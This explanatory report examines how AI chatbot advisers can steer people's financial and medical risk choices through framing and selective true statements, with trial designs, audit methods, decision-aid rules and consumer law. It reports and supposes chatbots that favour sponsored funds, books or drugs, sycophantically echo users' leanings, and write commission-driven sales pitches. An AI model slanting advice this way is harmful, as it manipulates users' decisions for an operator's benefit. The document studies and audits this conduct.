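They also tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a version with feedback, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A good record also raised trust in the models more than in the human advisers. If an AI adviser has been right about recipes and train times, people may therefore already trust it a good deal when it first describes an investment, although the experiment didn't test whether trust carries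 over between topics.

Feedback about risky choices is much less informative than an answer key. Suppose an adviser says that a fund has a 75% chance of gaining value in any year, when the true chance is 60%. A client suspects this and starts with even odds between the two figures. Each year of gains multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25, and each year of losses multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. After ten typical years, with six gains and four losses, the odds are

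1.25⁶ × 0.625⁴ ≈ 0.58

The client should still think there is a 37% chance that the adviser's exaggerated figure is right.

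## How could this influence be measured?

Suppose a share rose in 15 of the past 20 years. A researcher could offer people a ticket that pays £2 if the share rose in a year that a computer picks at random from those 20. The chance of winning is exactly 75%, but participants know only what an AI adviser tells them about the share. The researcher can then change the adviser's description and see whether people value the same ticket differently.

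### Three descriptions of one ticket

The trial starts with a fact sheet that lists the 20 yearly returns and the rules of the ticket. People should check the sheet even if a language model drafts it. When a model drafted the facts for *JANUS*, human reviewers changed 6.7% of the adverse facts but only 1.7% of the favorable ones.

The adviser uses this sheet to write descriptions that lean toward risk ("rose in 15 of the 20 years"), toward safety ("fell in 5 of the 20 years") or toward neither ("rose in 15 years and fell in 5"). All three contain the same information if each also includes the fact that no year was flat.

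A researcher could test selective presentation with a separate set of descriptions. "It rose in each of the past six years" and "it fell in four of its first seven years" can both be true of this share, but neither lets a reader work out the 75%. If the researcher mixed the two sets, nobody could tell whether wording or omission had changed people's choices.

A program can check every number in the descriptions against the sheet, and two people can check the rest. The researcher can also pay a separate group of readers to work out how many years the share rose, to test whether ordinary people can recover the facts. Each kind of description needs perhaps 20 versions, because if there were only one, a single memorable phrase could produce the whole result.

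A live chat would be more realistic, but researchers can't check its replies before the study, so they would need a filter that checks each reply before the participant sees it. Discarding conversations afterward because they contain false statements would spoil the random assignment, since people who draw false statements out of a chatbot may differ from other participants.

Researchers should ask participants which way they are leaning before randomly assigning them to a description. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked this of 1,510 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as pricing a ticket with a 50% chance of $3 or dividing money between a savings account and a real fund. Participants made some decisions alone and others after chatting with an AI. About 62% of the arguments the standard chatbot raised supported the person's initial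 leaning, yet the chats brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chats would push people further apart. A trial that recorded only average choices could have missed this convergence, because movements in opposite directions can cancel out.

The descriptions should also match in length and tone. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, and a humanlike manner might matter too. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people ask a chatbot for investment advice and varied its name, picture and tone. Participants who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to trust its competence more, and those who trusted its competence more saw less risk in following its recommendation. But the randomly assigned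 name, picture and tone had no significant effect on trust. The link may therefore reflect differences between people more than the chatbot's design, but keeping the manner constant takes little effort and rules it out as an explanation.

### Putting a number on risk appetite

The lottery ticket experiment by Bodenberger and Thommes used a selling procedure to find people's certainty equivalents. A price list also measures them and is easier to explain. Participants see 20 rows, each offering a choice between the ticket and a sure amount, rising from 10p in the first row to £2 in the last. Someone who prefers the ticket to £1.30 but takes a sure £1.40 has a certainty equivalent between those amounts. The computer picks one row at random and gives the participant whatever they chose there, so nobody gains by misstating a preference. The range of amounts on the list can influence the answers,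 so every group must see the same list.

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, used a list in which both options are gambles. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% for both options in the first row and rises by ten percentage points per row to 100%. At 40%, A pays $1.76 on average and B pays $1.60, but at 50%, B pays more on average. A person who is indifferent to risk therefore chooses A four times and then switches, while a more cautious person switches later.

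A third measure is the share of their money that people stake on the bet Gneezy and Potters used, which has a one-third chance of winning $2.50 for each dollar staked.

| Task | Measure | Risk-neutral person | Person with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list for the £2 ticket at 75% | Certainty equivalent | £1.50 | £1.13 |
| Holt-Laury list | Safe choices out of ten | 4 | 6 |
| Gneezy-Potters bet | Share of money staked | 100% | 14% |

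The Gneezy-Potters bet is profitable on average, so a risk-neutral person already stakes everything. If an adviser made that person bolder, the stake couldn't rise and the researcher would see no change. The Holt-Laury list gives every probability as a number, so it is a poor test of how people respond to a description. It is better suited to checking afterward whether their general attitude to risk has changed.

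Paying participants real money can change their choices, at least when the stakes are large. At the original stakes, about 40% of Holt and Laury's participants made six or more safe choices. When the prizes were 20 times larger, the figure was still 40% if the prizes were hypothetical, but 62% if they were paid. Most participants had made the low-stakes choices first, which could have affected the later ones, so Holt and Laury collected new data without this order effect in a follow-up to *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Even with real prizes, people's choices about a £2 ticket may not predict what they do with their savings.

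The tasks also give inconsistent results. In Holt and Laury's first list, 28 of 212 people switched to the riskier option and then back again, which a stable attitude to risk would not explain. Holt and Laury also cite an experiment in which people asked high prices to sell gambles but offered low prices to buy them, so they seemed to like risk when selling and dislike it when buying. A trial should therefore use the same procedure for everyone and give more weight to differences between groups than to the prices themselves.

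Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people and found that different measures agreed poorly with one another. They also estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't due to random error. Reliability averaged 0.25 for tasks with choices between gambles and similar decisions, 0.33 for investment tasks, and 0.61 for questions about how willing people are to take risks. By comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a correlation of 0.8 between two sessions as the usual evidence that a measure is reliable.

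Random error in measuring risk appetite doesn't bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups, but it reduces the benefit of measuring everyone's risk appetite beforehand and adjusting for it. This adjustment reduces the number of participants a trial needs by about the square of the correlation between the earlier and later measurements, which is 37% for a correlation of 0.61 but only 6% for 0.25. Because of the error, researchers could also find that an adviser made a group bolder without being able to identify which people it had influenced.

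Self-reports are more reliable, but a question about someone's general willingness to take risks may miss a change in how they value a particular lottery ticket.

### Beliefs, reliance or attitude?

Suppose people who read the description that leans toward risk value the ticket at £1.40 on average, and those who read the one that leans toward safety value it at £1.10. Asked for the chance of winning, the two groups answer 75% and 65%. For a risk-neutral person, that difference in beliefs is worth

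(0.75 − 0.65) × £2 = £0.20

which leaves £0.10 of the £0.30 gap unexplained. But for a person with square-root utility, the ticket is worth £2 × p², so the same beliefs produce a difference of

£2 × (0.75² − 0.65²) = £0.28

and leave only £0.02. Whether the description seems to have changed anything besides beliefs therefore depends on which utility function the researcher assumes.

The researcher can avoid that assumption by adding two groups who see only a number. One group prices a ticket with a 75% chance of winning, and the other prices a ticket that actually has a 65% chance, based on a share that rose in 13 of 20 years. If their average prices differ by £0.22, then beliefs explain roughly £0.22 of the original gap. The estimate is approximate because a group whose beliefs average 65% may include people who think the chance is 40% and people who think it is 90%.

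Asking people about their beliefs can affect the results. Some people who name a price first will then report a chance that justifies it, and some who report a chance first will work out their price from it. Half the participants should therefore estimate the chance first, and the other half should name their price first. A bonus for estimates close to the true chance would give everyone a reason to think about the answer.

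To measure reliance, the researcher asks for an estimate before and after the description and calculates the weight of advice, as Holstein and colleagues did. If people give less weight to the description that leans toward safety, the two groups' beliefs could differ even if everyone understood what they read.

Finally, all participants complete the same Holt-Laury list, with its odds in plain numbers, before they learn whether their ticket won. If those who read the description that leaned toward risk also make fewer safe choices on this list, the advice has changed their attitude to risk in general. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because a shift in the reference point for the ticket need not carry over to an unrelated gamble. The £0.10 could also come from ambiguity aversion or from a sense that the adviser was recommending the ticket.

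### How many people a trial needs

A simpler trial would offer each participant one choice, such as the ticket or a sure £1.20. Suppose 50% of one group chooses the ticket and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 55% in another. The number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. The terms in the second bracket measure how much individual choices vary.

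The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting a small effect takes many people. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 people per group. If one slanted description lowers the share to 45% and one with the opposite slant raises it to 55%, comparing the two takes only about 390 people per group. A researcher who mainly wants to know whether presentation matters should therefore compare two opposite slants, and add a balanced description only if the budget allows.

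Effects too small for most trials to detect can still matter when many people use the same adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. If 1% of them made one risky decision a week with its help, a shift of two percentage points in their choices would change 180,000 decisions a week. Akbulut and colleagues warn that harm too slight to matter to an individual may add up to large-scale harm across a society.

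### Auditing an adviser without a trial

An auditor can also test an adviser by changing one thing in the prompt, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the answers. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the finances of 800 real American households and asked what share of each household's savings should be in stocks. They asked about each household twice, changing only its answer to a survey question about willingness to take risk. The same person had given both survey answers, one in 2007 and the other in 2009.

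When Bakshi and colleagues changed a fact in the prompt, the recommended share of stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. It moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when they repeated an identical prompt. Without that control, an auditor could mistake a model's random variation for a response to the changed fact. The audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, much less than a trial with thousands of paid participants.

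To look for steering, the auditor can vary which fund earns the chatbot's operator a fee. The chatbot's instructions say it is the risky fund in half the runs and the stable fund in the other half. Suppose the chatbot leads with the risky fund's gains in 80 of 100 answers when that fund pays the fee, and in 50 of 100 when the stable fund does. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in ten thousand audits. A fact-checker who read all 200 answers sentence by sentence might still find no false statements, because the slant appears only when someone compares the answers.

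Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, ran a related audit on a simulated travel agency. One language model wrote a sales message knowing which trips paid the agency more. Another model, playing the traveler, rated the trip after reading either that message or a bare list of facts about the trip, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a decision to accept or decline. Across 143 pairs, the sales message led to 7.7 more acceptances per 100 than the list of facts. With a different model as the traveler, the difference was 3.5 per 100.

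Liu chose trips that the travelers were close to accepting or refusing, so the effect on an ordinary set of trips would probably be smaller. The comparison also mixes the effect of the commission with the effects of everything else that distinguishes a sales message from a list, such as lively prose. Asking for a sales message both times and changing only which trip pays the commission would separate these effects. Nobody knows whether real travelers would react as the models did.

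In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 readers to choose an e-book from a catalog in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. If promotion had no effect, people should have picked a sponsored title about 20% of the time, so the researchers could compare their results with that figure instead of deciding what a neutral description would look like. People using an ordinary search page, with sponsored titles near the top, picked one 22.4% of the time. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, so a company can't rely on complaints to reveal a problem.

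Choosing a book carries little risk, but the same method would work with investment funds. A researcher could have a chatbot promote a randomly chosen fund to each client, then compare how often clients choose the risky fund when it is promoted and when it isn't.

A sponsor swap can't detect a habit that is the same for every sponsor. If the chatbot leads with gains in 80 of 100 answers whichever fund pays the fee, the swap shows no difference, even though the chatbot may be making all its clients bolder. To find such a habit, the auditor could reverse the facts and ask about a share that rose in 5 of 20 years and fell in 15. A chatbot that mentions the more common outcome first would now lead with losses, so one that still leads with gains has a slant. The auditor can also restate the odds in the user's question, as Zhang and colleagues did with gain and loss wording.

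People outside the company can restate the odds, but they usually can't change the sponsor, because only the operator controls the chatbot's hidden instructions. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing these systems is hard without access to their objectives and logs.

Auditors also need to publish their code and the models' raw answers. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an audit in which most models had recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. They worked from a written description of the method and found three unnoticed software errors, each of which changed a reported rate by tens of percentage points.

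An audit can show that an adviser's text has changed, but not whether the change has affected anyone's choices. Audits and trials work well together, because researchers can use a suspicious pair of answers from an audit as the descriptions in a trial.

### Compared with what?

No description of a risk is plainly neutral, so the size and even the direction of an adviser's influence depend on the comparison. Suppose a trial with the £2 ticket produced these invented results:

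| What people saw | Share choosing the ticket over £1.20 |
|---|---|
| No description of the share | 40% |
| "Fell in 5 of the 20 years" | 45% |
| "Rose in 15 years and fell in 5" | 52% |
| "Rose in 15 of the 20 years" | 55% |
| The full record, time to ask questions and a quiz | 58% |

Leading with gains raised risk-taking by 15 points compared with no advice and by 3 points compared with stating both outcomes, but risk-taking was still 3 points lower than among people who had studied the full record. The 10-point gap between the two slanted descriptions doesn't depend on any of these benchmarks, and it shows that wording affects risk-taking but not which wording is better.

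Using no advice as the benchmark is easy and answers the practical question of what happens when people start consulting a chatbot. But uninformed choices aren't a good standard, because a change from what people would have done alone may well be an improvement. In Greubel and colleagues' index fund experiment, more than a third of people without advice chose the worse fund. Conlon and Schwardmann found that using their standard chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a right answer.

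Stating both outcomes together works for a single proportion, such as 15 years out of 20, but the adviser still has to put one first and choose a comparison group and time span. It also doesn't guarantee that people will choose consistently. When McKenzie and colleagues showed people both versions of a disease problem one after the other, the share choosing the sure option still differed by 16 points.

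The choice a client would make if well informed is closer to what most people want from an adviser. Researchers can approximate it by giving people the full record, plenty of time and a test of understanding. But the way the materials are written could itself affect what people choose, and their choices may change over time. In the survey behind Bakshi and colleagues' audit, 41% of people gave a different answer about their willingness to take risk when asked again two years later. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two interviews, so some people probably changed their minds for good reason. But in a laboratory study with no crisis in between, about a third of participants moved by at least two points on an eleven-point scale within six months. For people with no settled preference, a range of choices may be a fairer benchmark than a single choice. An adviser would then count as distorting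 their decisions only if it pushed them outside that range.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging influence by the process that produces it, using the deliberative poll as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses an issue in small groups and questions experts who disagree. Organizers record the citizens' opinions before and after. If a chatbot moves people's views in much the same direction as a deliberative poll does, that is some evidence that its influence is benign. This method doesn't require people to agree in advance on which opinion is right.

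In one experiment, 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six language models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers compared the average change in opinion on each of 65 proposals with the change in earlier deliberative polls. The two sets of changes were positively correlated among people who had discussed the proposals, but there was no clear relationship among those who had talked about travel. However, opinions had moved closer together in the polls, while they spread out slightly after the chats.

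The chatbots and the polls may have disagreed on some of the 65 proposals, even though their results were positively correlated overall. Where they shifted opinion in the same direction, people may still have changed their minds for different reasons. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. They also acknowledge that the experts who write the briefing materials can't do so from a "view from nowhere", so those experts, rather than the chatbot, have to choose what counts as a neutral presentation.

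A version for risk could ask groups of savers to read about cash and shares, question advisers who disagree, and then divide real money between cash and shares. The result would be hard to apply to an individual. Citizens who discuss a tax reform are all deciding on the same policy, but a 25-year-old and a retiree with identical information may have good reason to take very different risks. The researcher would need separate groups for different kinds of client, and would have to check whether the discussion itself had made people bolder or more cautious.

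## Which ways of presenting risk leave less room for steering?

Rules about how to describe a risk can leave an adviser with fewer choices. The most developed rules come from medicine. A patient decision aid is a leaflet or website that sets out the benefits and harms of each option to help someone choose between treatments or decide whether to have a screening test. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration, a group of researchers, publishes standards for these aids, partly to keep writers from accidentally nudging patients toward an option.

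### The rules and the evidence for them

The checklist in *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* includes the main rules for presenting probabilities. Writers should give the rate of each outcome, say which patients it applies to, and use the same denominator and time period for every option. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* also lists using both positive and negative wording, such as survival and death rates.

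Decision aids as a whole help people understand risks. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. In the 25 trials that measured risk perception, people who used an aid were 1.94 times as likely to perceive the risks accurately as people who received usual care. But usual care could mean general information or nothing, and an aid changes many things at once, so these trials can't show which rules made the difference.

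The evidence for individual rules is patchier. Nine experts reviewed it in *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021). They relied on their own knowledge of the field instead of a systematic search, which they acknowledge is a major limitation.

The best-supported rule is to give absolute risks, because switching between relative and absolute figures affects people's choices so much. Advisers also have good reason to say which group a percentage refers to. If a doctor says that an antidepressant carries a "30–50% chance" of a sexual problem, a patient may think she will have trouble in that share of her own sexual encounters, when the doctor meant that 30–50% of people who take the drug have a problem.

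Experiments also support using the same denominator for every risk. People compare "1 in 100" with "2 in 100" more easily than with "1 in 50", and they understand and remember risks out of 100 better than risks out of 10,000.

Little research directly compares the time periods used to present risk. Bonner and colleagues recommend using a single period mainly because mixing periods distorts comparisons. If a leaflet gives the lifetime risk of cancer but the five-year risk of heart disease, readers will see cancer as the greater danger.

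The evidence for stating both the good and the bad outcome is mixed. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* found that gain and loss wording affects how people perceive a probability and feel about it, but that the evidence that it changes health behavior is far weaker. In the two randomized trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, wording had no apparent effect on how well students and consumers understood the results. But people can understand both versions and still prefer different options, as some did when McKenzie and colleagues showed them both versions of the disease problem. Stating both outcomes takes little effort and probably helps, but it doesn't eliminate framing effects.

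Publishing standards also doesn't ensure that people follow them. *Assessing the quality and communicative aspects of patient decision aids* examined decision aids for early breast cancer and found that they met 64% of the criteria on average, and none met them all.

### Words with numbers beside them

An adviser who prefers words can print numbers next to them. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. Some participants saw only the probability phrases, some could also open a table of official definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each phrase.

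Without ranges in the sentences, 53% of participants' best estimates fell outside the official definitions, compared with 41% with ranges. The median reading of both "very unlikely" and "unlikely" was 33% without ranges. With ranges, it was 17% for "very unlikely" and 24% for "unlikely". The share of people who put at least some of the phrases in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%. The separate table made only a slight difference, so a chatbot's users probably wouldn't gain much from a help page that defines "likely".

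*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. The study compared defining uncertainty phrases in a separate table with printing ranges beside them.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Estimates that matched it (separate table) | Estimates that matched it (range beside phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
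| very unlikely | below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| likely | above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| very likely | above 90% | 19% | 37% |

The ranges roughly doubled the proportion of correct readings for the two most extreme phrases, but about 60% of all readings were still wrong, even though each sentence included the correct range. Budescu told SciDev.Net that participants' own views of how likely the events were may have affected their answers. Someone with a strong opinion about a stock might also let it affect how they read an adviser's figures.

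The official definitions are also part of the problem, because people ordinarily use "very likely" for chances well below 90%. When Budescu and his co-authors based the definitions on everyday usage, about 40% of readings in the Australian and British samples matched them, compared with 26% for the official definitions.

These experiments measured how people interpreted sentences, not what they chose. A phrase may also still encourage or discourage a choice when a number follows it. "Some possibility (30%)" and "quite uncertain (30%)" give the same chance, but the first may still sound like advice to go ahead, as it did to people who read about the migraine treatment. Bonner and colleagues also cite newer studies in which combining words with numbers led people to overestimate risks. If an adviser has a number, giving it alone leaves less room for steering.

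### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a drug that prevents strokes, and the chatbot's operator sells the drug. The chatbot gives the accurate but slanted answer in the left-hand column. The figures are invented for this example.

| Original | Rewritten | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "It halves the risk of a stroke." | "Among 1,000 people in their sixties with your condition, about 20 have a stroke within five years without the drug, and 980 don't. With the drug, about 10 do and 990 don't." | Absolute risks, a named group and a time period replace the relative risk. |
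| "Serious bleeding is unlikely, at about 3 in 1,000 users a year." | "Over the same five years, about 5 of the 1,000 have a serious bleed without the drug, and 995 don't. With it, about 15 do and 985 don't." | The period matches the one for strokes, and the reader can see how common bleeding is without the drug. |
| "And 80% of users have no stomach trouble." | "About 100 of the 1,000 have stomach trouble without the drug, and 900 don't. With it, about 200 do and 800 don't." | The harm appears as well as its absence, with the same denominator. |
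| (nothing) | "So if 1,000 people take the drug for five years, about 10 fewer have a stroke, 10 more have a serious bleed and 100 more have stomach trouble." | The chatbot does the subtraction for the reader. |

A denominator of 100 would be easier to remember, but 5 in 1,000 would then become half a person in 100. The rewritten answer shows that the drug prevents about as many strokes as it causes serious bleeds, which few readers would have guessed from the original.

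The chatbot has to use one time period, but it still has a good deal of discretion because it can choose which. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, the drug takes a while to work and prevents only one stroke in the first two years, but causes two extra serious bleeds every year. Over two years, there would be one fewer stroke and four more serious bleeds, so the drug would look much worse than it does over five.

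The chatbot can also decide how bad a bleed must be to count as serious, whether to mention stomach trouble, and which outcome to put first. It could describe the benefit as extra months of life instead of strokes avoided. Bonner and colleagues cite a study of statins in which fewer people took up the prescription when its benefit was described as longer life instead of lower risk. In another study they cite, people told that their breast cancer risk was above average were more inclined to choose treatment than people told it was below average, although the risks were the same.

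Experts disagree on how to handle uncertainty in the figures themselves. Describing it is one of the rules listed in *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials*, but Bonner and colleagues urge caution because ranges are hard to understand and can put people off an option. A chatbot could steer someone away from one treatment by giving a range for it and a single figure for another.

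An operator could remove much of this discretion with a fact box, a simple table of benefits and harms that has improved people's understanding and decisions in experiments. If the operator used the same outcomes, time period and order for every drug of a given type, the chatbot couldn't choose them to suit one product.

### Training a model on what its readers believe

A fact box needs figures from trials or records, but a chatbot often has only its own uncertain knowledge. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model to express that uncertainty so that readers form accurate beliefs. A model is linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts, so that, for example, 40% of the things they give a 40% chance turn out to be true. This definition depends on the probabilities readers arrive at, whatever words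 or numbers the model used.

To train the model, Band and colleagues first had it write many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model combined these into one paragraph, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the combined paragraph would express about 90% confidence in the first answer and about 5% in the second. They then trained the original model to write paragraphs like the combined ones.

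In the second step, the model wrote a paragraph and a simulated reader used it to put probabilities on the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true and the paragraph leads the reader to give it a probability q. The average reward is

0.7 × ln(q) + 0.3 × ln(1 − q)

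This is −0.61 when q is 70%, −0.69 when it is 50% and −0.76 when it is 90%. The model therefore does best when the reader's belief matches the true chance, and does worse if it sounds too sure or too doubtful.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small, now old model, on trivia. People who read its paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read paragraphs from a version trained only to get facts right, and answered at least about as accurately. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science and biomedical questions and to short biographies. However, the researchers told readers to ignore anything they already knew, which real clients won't do.

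If a model is right 70% of the time and expresses 70% confidence in everything, its readers' forecasts can be calibrated without helping them tell good claims from bad ones. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that their model expressed a wide range of confidence levels.

Training an AI financial adviser this way would be harder than training a model on trivia, because no one can tell from a single year's return whether "a 30% chance of a loss" was right. A developer would need many forecasts with known outcomes.

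Even perfect training of this kind wouldn't prevent framing effects. Suppose "rose in 15 of the 20 years" and "fell in 5 of the 20 years" both lead readers to believe that a ticket has a 75% chance of winning. Both sentences earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favor either one. If users rate cheerful answers more highly, training on those ratings could teach the model to lead with the gains.

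Band and colleagues rely on a proof that calibrated forecasts let people make the best decisions available to them. The proof assumes that people choose the option with the lowest expected loss, given how they value the outcomes. But framing can change how people value those outcomes even when they can see the odds, as the disease problem suggests. A reader can also judge the chance of a loss accurately without knowing how large the loss might be.

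### Warnings for users

Users may be able to resist a slanted adviser if they know what to expect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasize one side of an issue.

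The warning reduced the change in people's views by about 48% (95% confidence interval, 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, also telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue gave no significant extra protection. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI overall.

In the index fund experiment, by contrast, disclosing the bank's stake didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. The political warning may have worked better because it explained how a chatbot can mislead. People may also hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about which fund has lower fees. Orchinik and Rand didn't test financial or medical choices, or whether a warning also makes people resist good advice. If it does, it could lead some clients to take more risk, because they may disregard a chatbot's correct advice that an investment is dangerous.

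*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings that appear during a conversation. A browser extension sends each chatbot reply to a second language model, which flags possible problems such as overconfidence, invented facts and reliance on medical or legal advice. The 45 participants, all frequent chatbot users, had the extension for two weeks. It recorded the flags without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second.

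Afterward, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms, but their behavior changed much less. They challenged the reply, checked its facts or asked for sources in 10.8% of the messages they sent after a visible flag, compared with 8.7% after a hidden one, and the difference between the weeks was not statistically significant. In 64.7% of cases, they saw the flag but carried on with their task or changed the subject without questioning the reply.

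Some people may have checked the facts elsewhere, which the extension couldn't record. The study also had no separate control group, so other differences between the two weeks could have affected the results. The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and people tend to pay less attention to warnings they see often.

When the extension found nothing wrong, it displayed "No issues detected", which led some participants to trust the reply more. None of the extension's 14 named categories covers true facts that a chatbot has selected or worded to favor one option, so a slanted answer could pass the check and become more persuasive as a result.

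### What clearer answers cost

The rewritten answer about the stroke drug has 110 words, about four times as many as the original. Few people will read an answer that long to every casual question. Those who do may trust it more than they should, because longer explanations tend to make people more confident. In clinics, decision aids seem to add little time. In the trials covered by *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, consultations lasted 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used an aid during the visit, but were not longer when patients used one beforehand.

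Overload is a more serious problem. Bonner and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 19% of adults across 23 countries can at best count, sort and do basic arithmetic. The rewritten answer gives these readers a dozen counts before it reaches the three differences that matter most. Moving the last line to the top would help, with the counts in a table below for anyone who wants to check them.

Labels such as "poor" and "excellent" can also help people who struggle with numbers and can't tell from a figure like 9% whether to worry. But labels can also steer people. In one study, calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's perceived risk and intentions more than the number alone did. If the chatbot is allowed to call 15 serious bleeds in 1,000 "a small risk", it regains some of the discretion that the rules took away.

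Most decision aids are barely tailored to the patient. Of the 198 examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy*, 196 gave standardized risk estimates, and patients with limited health literacy had helped develop only four. A chatbot could do much better by using figures for the patient's own age group and explaining them again in simpler words, but each adjustment gives it another opportunity to steer. As a compromise, the chatbot could adapt its explanations while a fixed rule determines which figures it gives. An auditor could test this by posing as a confident reader and then as one who struggles with numbers, asking the same question both times, and comparing the answers.

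## Do laws and developers' rules cover advice that misleads with true statements?

A broker's chatbot could break consumer law in both the European Union and the United States by telling a client that a share returned 52.8% in its best year without mentioning that it lost 17.7% in another, even though nothing in that answer is false. A chatbot that says the share "rose in eight of the past ten years", rather than that it failed to rise in two, is less likely to break the law, which deals better with selective presentation than with a choice between equivalent wordings.

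### Consumer law without a falsehood

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, prohibits commercial practices whose "overall presentation" is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". The deception must concern one of several listed matters, including the product's benefits and risks and the trader's motives, and must be likely to change a decision about the product. Deciding not to buy counts, so a chatbot that scares clients away from a good investment could also break the rule.

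The directive also covers omissions. A trader can mislead consumers by leaving out information they need, presenting it unclearly, or hiding the fact that the trader is selling something. Authorities must allow for limits on space and time. Those limits might excuse an omission in a short radio advertisement, but rarely one by a chatbot that could have added a sentence.

National courts or regulators can order a trader to stop without proof of intent, negligence or actual loss, but they must judge how the average consumer would react. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe this consumer as reasonably well informed and observant. They also cite a 2024 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions.

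Authorities don't have to show that a particular percentage of consumers were misled. If a trial found that gain wording raised the share of people who bought a fund from 45% to 55%, that would be useful evidence. But as many as nine in ten people might have made the same choice either way, so a court would still have to decide what the typical reaction was.

The directive applies only to practices "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". It clearly covers a broker's chatbot describing the broker's own funds. A general chatbot is itself a product, so the directive also covers a developer's claim that the chatbot gives impartial advice. It is less clear whether the directive covers the chatbot's answer about somebody else's fund when nobody has paid to promote that fund.

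The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies a similar test. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and to affect what they do about a product (FTC, 2016). The agency judges an advertisement's "net impression" and looks at which phrases and images the advertiser puts together. It can also treat an omission as deceptive if the missing fact would have stopped a statement from misleading people.

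Truth in Advertising's *Truth Is Not Always a Defense* quotes a description of how courts decide whether an advertisement is deceptive, by looking at the "entire mosaic" instead of each tile. If someone asks an AI adviser about large losses on an investment, the answer "It rose in eight of the past ten years" could therefore be deceptive even if it is true, because it can give the false impression that large losses are unlikely.

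### The FTC's proposal on AI

In July 2026, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for purposes they don't disclose. The agency's chairman presented the statement as a response to ideological bias, but its reasoning could also cover a chatbot that secretly favors its operator's funds. The statement also argues that federal law overrides some state AI laws. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the main change as extending the law on deception from what companies claim about their AI products to how they design the models.

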